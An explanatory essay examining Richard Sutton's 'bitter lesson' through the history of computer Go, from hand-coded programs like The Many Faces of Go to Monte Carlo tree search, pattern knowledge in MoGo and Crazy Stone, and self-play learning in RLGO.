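# Computer Go and the bitter lesson: what the game's history shows about human knowledge and general methods

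## What is the bitter lesson, and what does it claim about Go?

The bitter lesson is Richard Sutton's claim that, in artificial intelligence, general methods beat built-in human knowledge in the long run, and by a large margin. He made it in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay on his website. By general methods he meant techniques, above all search and learning, that work on many problems and improve with more computation. He called the lesson bitter because researchers like to put what they know into their programs, and then see a less human-centred approach win.

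Sutton is a professor at the University of Alberta and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from reward and failure. He took his examples from chess, speech recognition, computer vision and Go. Go is a good test case because people have written programs with a great deal of Go knowledge, some, and very little, and have played them against one another. Sutton had himself co-written research on computer Go and supervised the doctorate of David Silver, a leading figure behind AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional player on the full board without a handicap.

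### The game, and why it is hard for a program

Go began in China more than 2,500 years ago. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and stones never move once placed. The empty points next to a stone along the lines are its liberties. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes it from the board. An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. A group with two eyes is permanently safe, since the opponent would have to fill both at once, but a surrounded group that can make only one eye will die. In a ladder, one player chases a group that is down to its last liberty. Each time the group extends and gains a liberty, the attacker takes it away. The chase zigzags across the board until the group hits the edge and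 is captured or reaches a friendly stone and escapes, so a single stone in a far corner can decide the fight. The game ends when both players pass. Each player then counts the territory their stones enclose, White adds a few points (the komi) for moving second, and the higher total wins.

Those are nearly all the rules, apart from one against repeating positions. Almost everything else a good player knows is experience and rules of thumb, such as that territory takes the fewest stones to secure in the corners, or which standard corner sequences (joseki) give both sides an acceptable result. A programmer can try to write this knowledge into a program.

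In principle a program needs none of it. Let $v^*(s)$ stand for the result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, that the player to move gets from position $s$ if both sides play perfectly. At the end of the game the score gives this value. In every earlier position,

$$v^*(s) = \max_a \left[-v^*(s_a)\right]$$

where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$, and the minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. A program could work back from the ends of all possible games and never make a mistake. But there are roughly $b^d$ lines of play, where $b$ is the number of legal moves in a position and $d$ the length of a game. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo, put $b$ at about 35 and $d$ at about 80 for chess, and at about 250 and 150 for Go. That makes some $10^{123}$ lines in chess and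 $10^{360}$ in Go.

So a program has to limit its search, and it can do so in two ways. It can look at only a few promising moves in each position, or it can stop after some number of moves and estimate who is winning, using what is called a value function. A program that cannot judge a position must search to the end of the game, and one that never looks ahead will lose stones in ladders. In chess, checkers and Othello, programs that searched all plausible lines to a certain depth and then applied an estimate became stronger than any human. This method failed in Go, and researchers widely thought that a good estimate was out of reach, because whether a group is alive can depend on a long sequence that nobody has played yet, and one large group often decides the game.

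### How ratings translate into results

Researchers compare Go programs on the Elo scale, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, then A's expected score against B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two players' Elo ratings. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 per cent, 200 points means 76 per cent, and 400 points means odds of ten to one. Komi usually includes half a point, which rules out draws, so in Go the expected score is the chance of winning.

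Take two versions of AlphaGo that Silver and colleagues entered in a tournament. One ran on a single machine and came out at 2890. The other ran on many machines and came out at 3140. The exponent is (2890 − 3140)/400 = −0.625, ten to that power is 0.237, and 1/1.237 gives 81 per cent. In their actual games the larger version won 77 per cent. (Anyone who checks the paper will find the formula with the exponential function where the power of ten should be. On that version a gap of 230 points would mean 64 per cent. The paper gives 79, which is what the power of ten yields.)

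Elo ratings are comparable only within the pool of players that produced them. Silver and colleagues anchored their scale to a rating of 2908 for Fan Hui, then the European champion, and gave the programs at most five seconds a move. A program rated 2900 in another pool may be much stronger or weaker than one rated 2900 on their scale.

Within one rating pool, though, ratings let us measure knowledge in terms of computation. The larger AlphaGo had 176 graphics processors against the smaller version's 8, and 1,202 ordinary processors against 48, so somewhat more than twenty times the hardware added about 250 points. This hardware supplied playing compute, which a program uses to choose each move, rather than training compute, which its makers use once to build it. The compute equivalent of a piece of knowledge is the factor by which computation would have to grow to give the same gain in strength.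 A trick that raised the smaller AlphaGo's rating by 250 points would have had a compute equivalent of over twenty, at least for that program and that range. The figure would differ for other programs.

### Sutton's argument

Sutton's argument starts with the cost of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Yet most researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. He says that massively more computation becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project.

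He then describes a pattern in four steps. Researchers build knowledge into their programs. This always helps in the short term, and it pleases them. In the long run the gains level off, and the knowledge may even get in the way. Eventually a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, scaling up search and learning. His example is chess, where a program using massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

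Falling prices alone do not lead to this conclusion. Suppose a piece of Go knowledge has a compute equivalent of four, and the price of computation halves every two years. After four years, a program without the knowledge will be as strong as an equally funded program with it is today. But the program with the knowledge can use the cheaper computation too, and if its advantage is a constant factor, it will keep the same lead. It loses that lead only if the benefit of the knowledge shrinks as computation grows, or if the knowledge prevents the program from making full use of the computation.

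Sutton gives reasons why this should happen. He grants that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other" but says that in practice they tend to. Researchers who spend time on one have less for the other, and they become attached to the approach they have invested in. The knowledge also tends to complicate a program in ways that make it less able to use more computation. An experimenter can test this last reason by adding computation to two versions of a program, one with the knowledge and one without, and seeing whether the gap between them closes. The other reasons are about how researchers behave, so only the history of the field can provide evidence for or against them.

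Sutton ends the essay by arguing that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop building those contents in and build in only "the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". He wants programs that discover things, and he thinks that building in human discoveries makes it harder to see how discovery works. This advice goes further than his forecast. If a Go program turned out stronger with some human knowledge than without it at every feasible scale, that would be evidence against the forecast. The advice could still hold, because Sutton's interest there is in how discovery works, which a Go program's rating does not measure.

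### The passage on Go

Sutton discusses Go in one paragraph, without naming a Go program or giving any figures. In that paragraph and his general argument, he makes five claims that people can check against the record.

1. Early researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search, by using human knowledge or the special features of the game. The old programs themselves can confirm or refute this. It is unlikely to hold without qualification, since Silver and colleagues describe GNU Go, a well-known program of the older type, as using the best search methods of its day.

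2. All those efforts proved "irrelevant, or worse" once programs searched effectively at scale. The way to test this is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures what is lost. If a program plays as well without its hand-coded knowledge, the knowledge was irrelevant. If it plays better, the knowledge was worse than that. If it plays worse, Sutton is wrong about that program at that amount of computation, though he could still be right at ten times the amount, which is why a single ablation at a single scale proves little either way.

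3. Search at scale was what made the difference. Much depends on the word "effectively" in Sutton's sentence. Go programs did not get strong because somebody ran the chess recipe on a bigger computer. They improved after researchers found a different kind of search in 2006, Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of moves step by step, spends more effort on the moves whose results so far look good, and in its original form judges positions by playouts, fast simulated games to the end. A fair test therefore has to separate what the new method contributed from what the extra computation contributed.

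4. Learning a value function by self-play, that is, from games a program plays against itself, was also important. Here the comparison is between programs with and without such a function, and between functions that learned from self-play and functions that learned from human games. AlphaGo makes an awkward witness, because the player whose self-play games trained its value function had itself started out by imitating humans.

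5. Work on knowledge held back the work that scaled. Of the five this is the hardest to check, as it concerns what researchers would have done otherwise. Sutton's evidence is the order of events: the knowledge came early, and the much greater success came "only much later". That order is also what one would expect if the researchers had simply been waiting for faster machines or for a better idea.

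### Four kinds of Go knowledge

The results of these tests depend on what counts as human knowledge, a phrase that people on all sides use loosely. Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced a successor to AlphaGo, made by Google's DeepMind, that had learned without human games. They described other systems that draw on "enormous amounts of human expertise and data", and in the next sentence called all of it human knowledge. But a rule written by a programmer is very different from a collection of a hundred thousand games, and a program can have either without the other. The AlphaGo of 2016 contained four kinds of Go knowledge.

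| Kind | What it is | Example in AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Legal moves, captures, the end of the game and the scoring | The program simulates games to the end and scores them |
| Hand-coded knowledge | Facts or rules of thumb that a programmer wrote into the program | An input that marks the moves that succeed in capturing stones in a ladder |
| Knowledge from human games | Skill that the program learned from records of human play | A network that learned to predict moves from 160,000 games by strong amateurs on an online server |
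| Structural assumptions | Things that the design takes for granted about the problem | The network treats the board as a 19-by-19 image, and the program treats rotated positions as equivalent |

Sutton's wording clearly covers hand-coded knowledge. Michael Nielsen, in notes on the essay, took its target to be "expert domain knowledge", and hand-coded rules of thumb are the clearest example. Such knowledge can still be hard to separate from the rules of the game. One of AlphaGo's inputs marked whether a move was legal and did not fill one of the player's own eyes. The rules determine which moves are legal, but the second condition is advice, because filling one's own eye is often legal and nearly always a mistake.

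Sutton does not mention the rules of Go in the essay. On a literal reading they are human knowledge of the domain, but he presumably does not object to a program having them. A program cannot search ahead in Go without knowing what a move does, and the chess program whose victory he celebrates had the rules of chess.

Readers can cite Sutton's essay both for and against AlphaGo's training on human games. Sutton praises speech recognition systems for learning from "huge training sets", and those sets consist of human speech. He also says that learning, like search, lets researchers use massive computation, and a network that learns from millions of expert positions does that. But a program that imitates experts contains what humans have discovered about Go, and he ends the essay by telling researchers to avoid that.

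The trouble is worst with structural assumptions, where Sutton contradicts himself. He closes by telling researchers to stop looking for "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". Three paragraphs earlier, he approves of vision networks that use only "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution means applying the same small pattern detector at every point of an image. This is an assumption about space, namely that a local shape means much the same wherever it appears. An invariance is a symmetry. Go programs use both convolution and invariances, so the contradiction is directly relevant to them.

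AlphaGo's treatment of board symmetry fits the bitter lesson only in part. A Go board is equivalent under eight rotations and reflections, and some earlier programmers built this fact into the pattern detectors of their networks. Silver and colleagues report that this may help a small network but hurts a larger one, because it stops the detectors from picking out particular asymmetric shapes. This matches Sutton's pattern, in which built-in knowledge helps at first and gets in the way at scale. But Silver and colleagues still used the symmetry in other ways. They trained on all eight versions of each position, and during play they had the network evaluate a randomly chosen version, so that the search averaged over the eight.

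Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a critic of deep learning, wrote about built-in structure a year before Sutton's essay. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) described any mind or program as a function of its innate algorithms, innate ways of representing the world, innate knowledge, and experience. DeepMind had presented AlphaGo Zero, the successor that learned from self-play, as starting from a blank slate. Marcus replied that DeepMind had supplied the rules, the layout of the board, convolution, a procedure for handling symmetries, and the tree search. He concluded that the AlphaGo programs showed the power of "building in the right stuff to begin with".

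Much of this is compatible with Sutton, who wants search built in and counts it as a general method. Marcus calls tree search innate machinery and Sutton calls it the method that won, but they are describing the same fact, so no experiment on Go could decide between them. They do disagree about the parts specific to the board. Here Marcus drew a comparison with an earlier DeepMind system that had learned Atari video games without tree search and without being told the rules. He suspected that it would have failed at Go. That is plausible, but it was a guess, and failure would not have shown which of the missing parts mattered.

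Marcus also complained that each version of these programs could play only one game, whereas a person can move to a board of another size without starting over. This is no objection to Sutton if "general" describes the method and not the finished program. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which accepts the bitter lesson, makes this distinction using protein folding. It argues that as computation grows, people will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but the system will still gain from working on proteins alone. Similarly, a program that plays only Go can be a product of general methods, provided that its skill came from search and learning and not from Go knowledge its programmers wrote in.

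## Did the hand-built Go programs fail because they relied on human knowledge?

Until 2006 the strongest Go programs relied on hand-coded knowledge. For more than thirty years they stayed far below good human players, and then programs that judged positions by random playouts overtook the hand-coded ones within about a year. Sutton takes this as evidence that relying on human knowledge was a mistake. But the hand-coded programs may instead have failed because nobody knew how to judge a whole Go position, with or without human knowledge, or because the computers of the time were too slow for any other method to do better.

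### How Many Faces of Go chose a move

Most developers of strong programs kept the details secret, but the American David Fotland published those of his program, The Many Faces of Go, which won the United States computer championship in 1988, 1991 and 1992. *Knowledge Representation in The Many Faces of Go* (Fotland, 1993) describes the program after ten years of part-time development, when it had about 30,000 lines of code for playing Go. Before each move, the program went through roughly four steps.

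1. It described the position. It found the strings of touching stones, counted their liberties and graded each link between two strings, from "already cut" to "connected solidly". It combined linked strings into groups and counted the eyes each group could make, with separate counts for when its owner moved first and when the opponent did.
2. It looked for emergencies, such as a large group in danger. If it found a reasonable move to deal with one, it considered nothing else.
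3. It collected candidate moves. They came from about 200 rules, a database of more than 36,000 joseki moves, and several hundred patterns of 8 by 8 points, each with a sequence of moves attached.
4. It played the candidate sequences out internally, continued until no group's survival depended on the next move, and scored the result. Each point of the board got a value between +1 and −1 according to how firmly one side controlled it, and the total was the predicted score.

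Hand-built Go programs use human knowledge at every step, and much of it comes from search that human players did long ago. For example, a group whose only eye space is four empty points in a row is safe, because if the opponent plays one of the two middle points, the owner plays the other and has two eyes. If the four points form a square, the group is dead. If a programmer writes these two facts into the program, it doesn't have to work them out in every game.

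### How strong the programs became

Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards. One rank is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before the game. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* puts a program that Jon Diamond wrote around 1973 at 20 to 25 kyu. Fotland gave Many Faces an American rank of 13 kyu in 1993. Bouzy and Cazenave's survey *Computer Go* (2001) put the best programs at 5 kyu, about the level of an average club player and fifteen to twenty ranks above Diamond's program of about 28 years earlier.

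Hand-built Go programs were still improving in the 1990s. Martin Müller, a computer scientist and strong amateur player who wrote a hand-built program called Explorer, listed the games that winners of the Ing Cup, the oldest international tournament for Go programs, won against people. The programs needed 17 handicap stones in 1991 and 13 in 1995 (Müller 2015, *Computer Go Research*). In 1998, Müller's *Computer Go: a Research Agenda* described "impressive progress over the last decade".

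The 5 kyu figure overstates the programs' strength, though. Bouzy and Cazenave estimate that a program played at about 15 kyu against an opponent who had learned its weaknesses. Müller demonstrated this at the 1998 US Go Congress against Many Faces, which won the Ing Cup a few months later. He was a 6 dan amateur, so a 5 kyu opponent should have needed about 10 stones against him and a 15 kyu opponent about 20. He gave the program 29 stones and won by six points.

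Müller judged most of the program's moves in that game reasonable (*Two Representative Computer Go Games*, 2001). But he killed one of its groups with a combination that exploited a hidden dependency between two eye areas, each of which looked safe. A program that counts eyes one area at a time is likely to miss such a dependency. The programmer's rules were right about most positions, but a human opponent could steer the game into positions where they were wrong.

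### What kind of search they avoided

The hand-built Go programs searched constantly, so Sutton's claim that early researchers put their effort into avoiding search is wrong if taken literally. Bouzy and Cazenave, who had each written Go programs, point out that a Go program had to search in order to evaluate, which reversed the order familiar from chess. It tried out moves in one part of the board to determine whether a string could escape capture, whether two strings could connect and whether an eye would hold.

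They did avoid deep search of the whole board. Bruno Bouzy's slides *MCTS for Computer Go* give the depth of that search as two or three moves in what he calls the old approach. Handtalk, which won the Ing Cup four times between 1993 and 1997, considered about four moves on the whole board and did little search of any kind. Its author, Chen Zhixing, thought many other things mattered more than search, so he fits Sutton's description well.

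The others relied on human knowledge mostly because searching without it was impractical. The simplest way to evaluate a position is to count each side's stones and the empty points next to only that side's stones. This takes almost no Go knowledge or time, but it is correct only when the board is so full that nothing is left to interpret. Bouzy and Cazenave estimated that a full-size game reaches that stage after about 720 moves, whereas people stop after about 250 because they can see who owns what. No computer could search 720 moves deep. To stop earlier, a program had to recognise dead groups and territory, which was slow. Fotland wrote that a chess program on a personal computer could examine 100,000 positions per move, while Many Faces examined fewer than 100.

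Diamond's program was probably the first to apply alpha-beta search, the standard chess method, to Go. Alpha-beta search skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. The program beat a beginner, but one program on a 1973 computer is weak evidence about the method.

### Why adding more did not help

Developers could keep adding rules, but Bouzy and Cazenave report that new knowledge interacted with the existing knowledge "in unpredictable ways". A rule that fixed the program's play in one type of position would spoil it in another. Even programmers who were very good players found it hard to write rules without exceptions. The amount of knowledge also did not determine how strong a program was. A typical program had about 3,000 patterns, while Goemate, Handtalk's successor and one of the best programs, had 40.

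Better knowledge did not always help either. For his doctorate, Bouzy built a model of a Go player from what strong players said while they were thinking, and then a simpler one from what novices said. The novice version played better. He and Cazenave explain that the expert version used high-level concepts without the low-level knowledge beneath them. Fotland had his program compare its choices with professional games and save the pattern around any move it had not considered, but this was much less useful than he had expected. Many of those moves belonged to difficult fights, where the professional had chosen by reading ahead and the local pattern did not determine the move.

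Faster computers alone could not make up for this, because the evaluation made errors. Fotland wrote that he tried to let his rules suggest only reasonable moves, so that these errors would be less likely to make the program play a terrible one. The danger grows with the number of moves considered. Suppose the evaluation of each move is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the program compares five equally good moves. On average, the highest-scoring move will look about 12 points better than it is. With fifty moves, the figure is about 22 points. If a faster computer lets the program consider more moves, and some of them are bad, the program has more chances to overrate a bad one.

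The evidence is mixed on whether faster computers helped the hand-built programs. An archived version of Wikipedia's article *Computer Go* says that the classical programs "gained almost nothing" from more computing power. But the British Go Association's review *Many Faces of Go, version 11.0* found that Many Faces played better with more time, unlike some of its rivals. Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge makes a program less able to use computation seems right for much of this generation. But the cause was that errors in the programs' evaluation did not shrink as computers got faster, and a learned evaluation with errors of the same size would have the same problem.

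### Programs of the 1990s with little Go knowledge

The physicist Bernd Brügmann tried a different kind of evaluation in 1993. His program Gobble, as Bouzy and Cazenave describe it, played on a 9-by-9 board and contained one piece of Go advice, not to fill your own eyes. To choose a move, it played hundreds of simulated games to the end. The value of a point was the average score of the simulated games in which Gobble's side played there first. Gobble tried moves roughly in order of their values so far, with random swaps that became rarer as the simulations went on.

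An average of $n$ games has an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The scores vary over about 100 points, so an estimate accurate to one point takes about 10,000 games:

$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} = 1$$

Gobble played between 500 and 1,000 games, which by the same formula leaves an error of three to four and a half points. A second version played 400 games, kept the four best moves and played 400 more games for each, for a total of 2,000.

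The first version held its own against Many Faces with a handicap of three stones, and the second played decently with two. Bouzy and Cazenave do not make clear which program received the stones, but it was almost certainly Gobble, because the version that did more simulation needed the smaller handicap. They also write that such a program "beats" more complex ones on small boards, which is hard to reconcile with Gobble needing a handicap. Even two stones are a big head start on a board of 81 points. So Gobble, which had almost no Go knowledge, was clearly weaker than the hand-built Many Faces, but it improved with more computation.

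Others trained programs through self-play with temporal-difference learning, which Sutton had published in 1988. In this method, a program adjusts its estimate of a position towards its own later estimates in the same game. Nicol Schraudolph, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski trained a plain neural network this way on the small board, and it needed 659,000 games to beat Wally, a very weak free program. They then had the network predict who would end up owning each point, and made it treat rotated, reflected and colour-reversed positions as equivalent. The improved network beat Wally after 3,000 games, so the new design had the same effect as playing about 220 times more training games.

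Markus Enzenberger went further and built Go concepts such as liberties, eyes and whether a string could be captured into his network, NeuroGo. After 4,500 games against itself, it could beat Many Faces at level 8 of 20, while the network of Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski could beat it only at level 3. According to Bouzy and Cazenave, no program that relied on this kind of learning alone played as well as the best hand-built ones. At the scale of the 1990s, learning worked better when the network was given Go knowledge and structural assumptions.

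### When Monte Carlo programs overtook them

Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone, which used Monte Carlo tree search, won the 9-by-9 tournament at the 2006 Computer Olympiad. GNU Go, a hand-built program, still won on the full board. A year later MoGo, which also used Monte Carlo tree search, won the full-board tournament.

The gap became very wide. In the rating pool that Silver and colleagues assembled for AlphaGo, GNU Go was rated 431 Elo and Fuego 1148. Fuego was a Monte Carlo program without deep neural networks, from Müller's group at the University of Alberta. With a lead of 717 points, it should win about 98 per cent of its games against GNU Go. But this does not show what a program gains by having no hand-coded knowledge, because Fuego contained some too.

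### Which explanation fits

Human knowledge as such was not the obstacle, because some hand-built programs that relied on it were strong on particular problems. GoTools, by Thomas Wolf, combined alpha-beta search with many hand-coded patterns to decide whether a completely surrounded group lives or dies. It solved problems at the level of a strong 5 dan amateur and found a mistake in a dictionary of such problems. In certain late endgame positions, a program based on a mathematical theory of independent local games played one point better than professionals did. In both kinds of problem, unlike in ordinary positions, the program can tell exactly when a line of play has ended and what it is worth.

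Play on the small board also supports the view that what the programs lacked was a usable way to evaluate whole positions. The full tree of the 9-by-9 game has about $10^{85}$ positions, fewer than the $10^{123}$ of chess, yet programs were still weak on it long after chess programs had reached the top level of play. Bouzy and Cazenave attributed this to the difficulty of evaluation and rejected the objection that people had simply worked less on the small board.

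Hardware is harder to rule out as an explanation. Brügmann had the idea of evaluating by playouts thirteen years before it succeeded, and his program, Gobble, ran too few simulated games. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that across Go programs, ten times as much computing power goes with about 246 more Elo points, but this correlation cannot separate the effect of faster computers from that of the ideas that arrived with them. A faster computer alone would probably not have been enough for Gobble. Suppose a move threatens to capture a group, and the opponent has exactly one reply that saves it. In nearly random games the opponent seldom finds that reply, so the move looks excellent, and a million games would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong value. Monte Carlo tree search corrects this by playing more and more of its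 games with the replies that work. Plaat, who grew up with the chess method, writes in *Learning to Play* (2020) that the new search worked much better in Go than the chess method did.

The record therefore doesn't clearly show whether the hand-built programs failed for lack of a good evaluation or for lack of computation, because the evaluation that finally worked relied on computing many playouts. To separate the two causes, someone would have to run the 2006 search with the few thousand playouts per move that a 1993 computer could manage.

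Another possible explanation is how the computer Go community was organised, which Müller thought in 1998 held back progress at least as much as the technical problems did. Many Faces was one man's part-time project, and competitors did not share their code. Sutton calls the effort that went into Go knowledge enormous, but it was spread over many people who each started from scratch. Nobody made a large, open, well-funded attempt to build a Go program by hand, so nobody knows how far one would have got.

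In the 1980s and 1990s, programs with a great deal of Go knowledge were stronger than programs without it, so Sutton's "irrelevant, or worse" is too harsh for that period. It is fairer for one part of that knowledge after 2006, the rules for combining groups and territory into a judgement of the whole board, because playouts did that job better. Developers gave up those rules quickly once they saw the alternative, which counts a little against Sutton's picture of researchers too attached to their approach to change. Fotland rebuilt Many Faces around Monte Carlo search and kept much of his Go knowledge to guide it.

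## How much Go knowledge did the Monte Carlo programs contain?

Like Fotland's program, the other strong Monte Carlo programs all combined a general search method with Go knowledge. Their developers often measured how much a piece of this knowledge helped by playing matches with and without it, usually against GNU Go. These matches are the kind of ablation needed to test Sutton's claim about human knowledge.

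### How the search chooses a move

The program builds a tree of positions in memory, starting with only the current position. For every move from a position, it records how many playouts have gone through that move and the share won by the player making it. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) divides the work into four steps, which the program repeats thousands of times.

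1. Select. Starting from the current position, the program goes down the tree, taking the move with the highest score at each node, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expand. It adds this position to the tree.
3. Play out. From there it plays a quick game against itself to the end and notes who won.
4. Update. It adds the result to the record of every node it passed on the way down.

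When time runs out, the program normally plays the move with the most playouts.

The best-known score for the selection step is UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006. In position $s$ the program takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the share of playouts won through that move, $N(s,a)$ the number of those playouts, $N(s)$ the number through the position as a whole, and $c$ a constant that the programmer sets. The square root is a bonus for moves the program knows little about.

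Suppose $c$ is 0.5 and a position has had 1,000 playouts. Move A has won 55 per cent of its 600 playouts, and move B has won 40 per cent of its 20. A scores 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.60 and B scores 0.40 + 0.29 = 0.69, so the program tries B, although its win rate is lower. If B keeps winning 40 per cent, its score drops below A's after about 22 more playouts, and the program returns to A.

The formula contains nothing specific to Go. Kocsis and Szepesvári also proved that with unlimited time and memory the records converge to the results of perfect play, even if the playouts are random. Go knowledge would add nothing at that limit, so part of Sutton's claim has been proved. But no program can search the whole game, so the useful question is whether Go knowledge loses its value as playouts increase within the range that real programs reach.

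### The barest program

Playouts made of purely random legal moves are unusable because the players fill their own eyes. Living groups then die, their removal makes room for more stones, and the game can go on almost indefinitely. Bouzy and his colleague Bernard Helmstetter, who wrote the first competitive Monte Carlo programs, therefore forbade moves inside a player's own eyes, as Gobble had. *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* (Gelly and Silver, 2011) reports that this rule was the only hand-coded knowledge in their basic version.

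The first version of MoGo contained slightly more Go knowledge. In *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, Wang and Gelly (2007) call its playouts "pure random", but the playouts also favoured moves that captured stones. This version reached a rating of 1647 on the Computer Go Server, where programs play one another on the 9-by-9 board and GNU Go's rating is fixed at 1800. The 153-point gap means an expected score of 29 per cent against GNU Go, and in Wang and Gelly's matches the pure random mode won 26 per cent of its games at five seconds a move. So a general search with two pieces of Go knowledge could already sometimes beat one of the best hand-built programs, at least on the small board.

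### Patterns in the playouts

Bouzy put Go knowledge into playouts before programs used Monte Carlo tree search. His program Indigo used patterns to choose moves in its simulated games, and it avoided points that nearly always ended up with the same owner. Indigo won bronze medals on the full board at the Computer Olympiads of 2004 and 2006. The medals don't measure how much the patterns helped, because Indigo played against other programs and not against a version of itself without them.

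MoGo's developers took their patterns from Indigo and did run that comparison. *Modification of UCT with Patterns in Monte-Carlo Go* (Gelly, Wang and colleagues, 2006) introduced MoGo as the first Go program to use UCT. In its improved playouts, the side to move looks at the opponent's last move and follows the first of these rules that applies.

1. If that move left some of its stones with a single liberty, it saves them.
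2. If one of the eight points around that move matches a pattern, it plays there.
3. If it can capture something anywhere, it does.
4. Otherwise it plays a random move.

Each pattern covers the three-by-three block of points centered on the candidate move and describes a common shape, such as a move that cuts two enemy stones apart. MoGo had a handful of patterns, while a typical hand-built program had thousands.

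In Wang and Gelly's tests against GNU Go on the small board, with 70,000 playouts per move, the purely random version of MoGo won 41.2 per cent of its games and the version with the rules won 80 per cent. They also found that the estimates became less accurate if MoGo looked for the same patterns across the whole board. The patterns helped mainly by producing sensible local sequences in which a threat gets an answer. MoGo's first rule likewise produces answers to threats to capture, because nearly random games make such threats look stronger than they are.

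Rémi Coulom gave Crazy Stone patterns too, but he took their weights from human games. Coulom (2007), in *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go*, treats a move as a team of features, such as its local shape, its distance from the last move and whether it captures something. Each feature $i$ has a strength $\gamma_i$, and the probability of a move is the product of its features' strengths divided by the sum of these products over all legal moves:

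$$P(m) = \frac{\prod_{i \in m}\gamma_i}{\sum_{m'}\prod_{i \in m'}\gamma_i}$$

Coulom fitted the strengths to 652 games by strong players on an online server, counting each move played as a win over all the alternatives. Saving a string that has just come under threat of capture, when no ladder is involved, got a strength of 11.37. Leaving one's own stones open to immediate capture got 0.06. The method combines hand-coded knowledge with knowledge from human games, because the programmer chose the features and the fit to human games set their strengths.

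The fitted model gave its top rank to the move actually played in 34.9 per cent of positions from other games. But a program that always played the model's top-ranked move was, in Coulom's words, "a terribly weak Go player", because it made huge blunders. The model's knowledge was useful only when combined with search.

### Knowledge in the tree

Crazy Stone also used the weights to decide which moves to search. At each node it considered only the few moves that the model ranked highest and added more as playouts accumulated, a method Coulom calls progressive widening. Under his schedule, a position with 10,000 playouts gets 14 candidate moves, out of as many as 361 on the full board. Progressive widening is a general method, but Crazy Stone used Go knowledge to choose the order in which moves were added.

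Coulom tested this against GNU Go. On the full board, Crazy Stone lost all 192 games without patterns, and all 192 again with patterns in the playouts only. With progressive widening as well, it won 37.5 per cent. A win rate of zero can't be converted to Elo, but a program that loses 192 games out of 192 very probably has a true win rate below 1.6 per cent. Progressive widening was therefore worth at least 600 Elo points. On a 2007 processor, search without this knowledge had almost no chance against GNU Go on the full board.

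Gelly and Silver (2007), in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, obtained a large gain with much less knowledge of Go. Their method, rapid action value estimation (RAVE), credits a move with the result of every playout in which the player made it at any later point, as Gobble had done in 1993. One playout therefore provides information about dozens of moves. As playouts accumulate, the program relies more on the ordinary averages. RAVE assumes that the value of a move hardly depends on what is played elsewhere first, which is often true in Go but false in many tactical fights. In their tests, MoGo did best when it relied on the rapid estimates until a move's position had received a thousand or more playouts.

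MoGo's developers then went back to writing rules by hand. In *Adding expert knowledge and exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Chaslot, Fiter and colleagues (2009) gave the tree search preferences familiar to any Go teacher: play on the third line, stay off the first, connect when the opponent threatens to cut, and avoid wasteful triangles. On the full board, the version with these rules won 63.9 per cent of games against the one without them, a gain of about 100 Elo points.

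The rebuilt Many Faces of Go had more of this kind of knowledge than most programs. In 2008 it won the Computer Olympiad on both the small and the full board. The earlier, hand-built version had lost to Müller in 1998 with a 29-stone handicap, but in March 2009 the new version beat a professional, James Kerwin, with a six-stone handicap. Couëtoux and colleagues list only the wins of such programs, so it may have lost other games. These results do not show how much of the improvement came from Fotland's old knowledge and how much from the search, which every rival now used too.

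### Knowledge learned by self-play

A program can also get its Go knowledge from its own games. In 2007 Silver, Sutton and Müller presented RLGO, which estimates the chance of winning from small local shapes. Its features are all the arrangements of black, white and empty points in squares of up to three by three, at every place on the nine-by-nine board. There are $3^9$ = 19,683 arrangements of a three-by-three square and 49 places to put one, which accounts for nearly all of RLGO's million features. The program learned a weight for each feature from self-play by temporal-difference learning, and shared weights between rotated, reflected and shifted copies of the same shape.

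The learning method, Sutton's temporal-difference learning, is general and works on any problem with a sequence of predictions. The features are specific to Go, or at least to board games in which local shape matters. The designers built in the assumption that local shape matters, but the program learned which shapes are good. This is close to what Sutton recommends.

On its own, RLGO had a rating of 1350 on the Computer Go Server. A later version retrained the weights before every move, using simulated games from the current position, and reached 2100. It was the strongest small-board program that did not use Monte Carlo tree search. The features stayed the same, and the 750-point gain came from learning during play.

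Gelly and Silver tried RLGO's knowledge in two places inside MoGo, one of which was the search tree. MoGo has no information about the moves in a position it has just added to the tree, so they started those moves with RLGO's estimates, which worked best when given the same weight as 50 playouts. This raised the win rate against GNU Go from 60 to 69 per cent, a larger gain than came from the estimates MoGo's developers had written by hand. However, Couëtoux and colleagues, one of whom had worked on MoGo, report that nobody reproduced the gains from values learned in this way and that MoGo dropped them.

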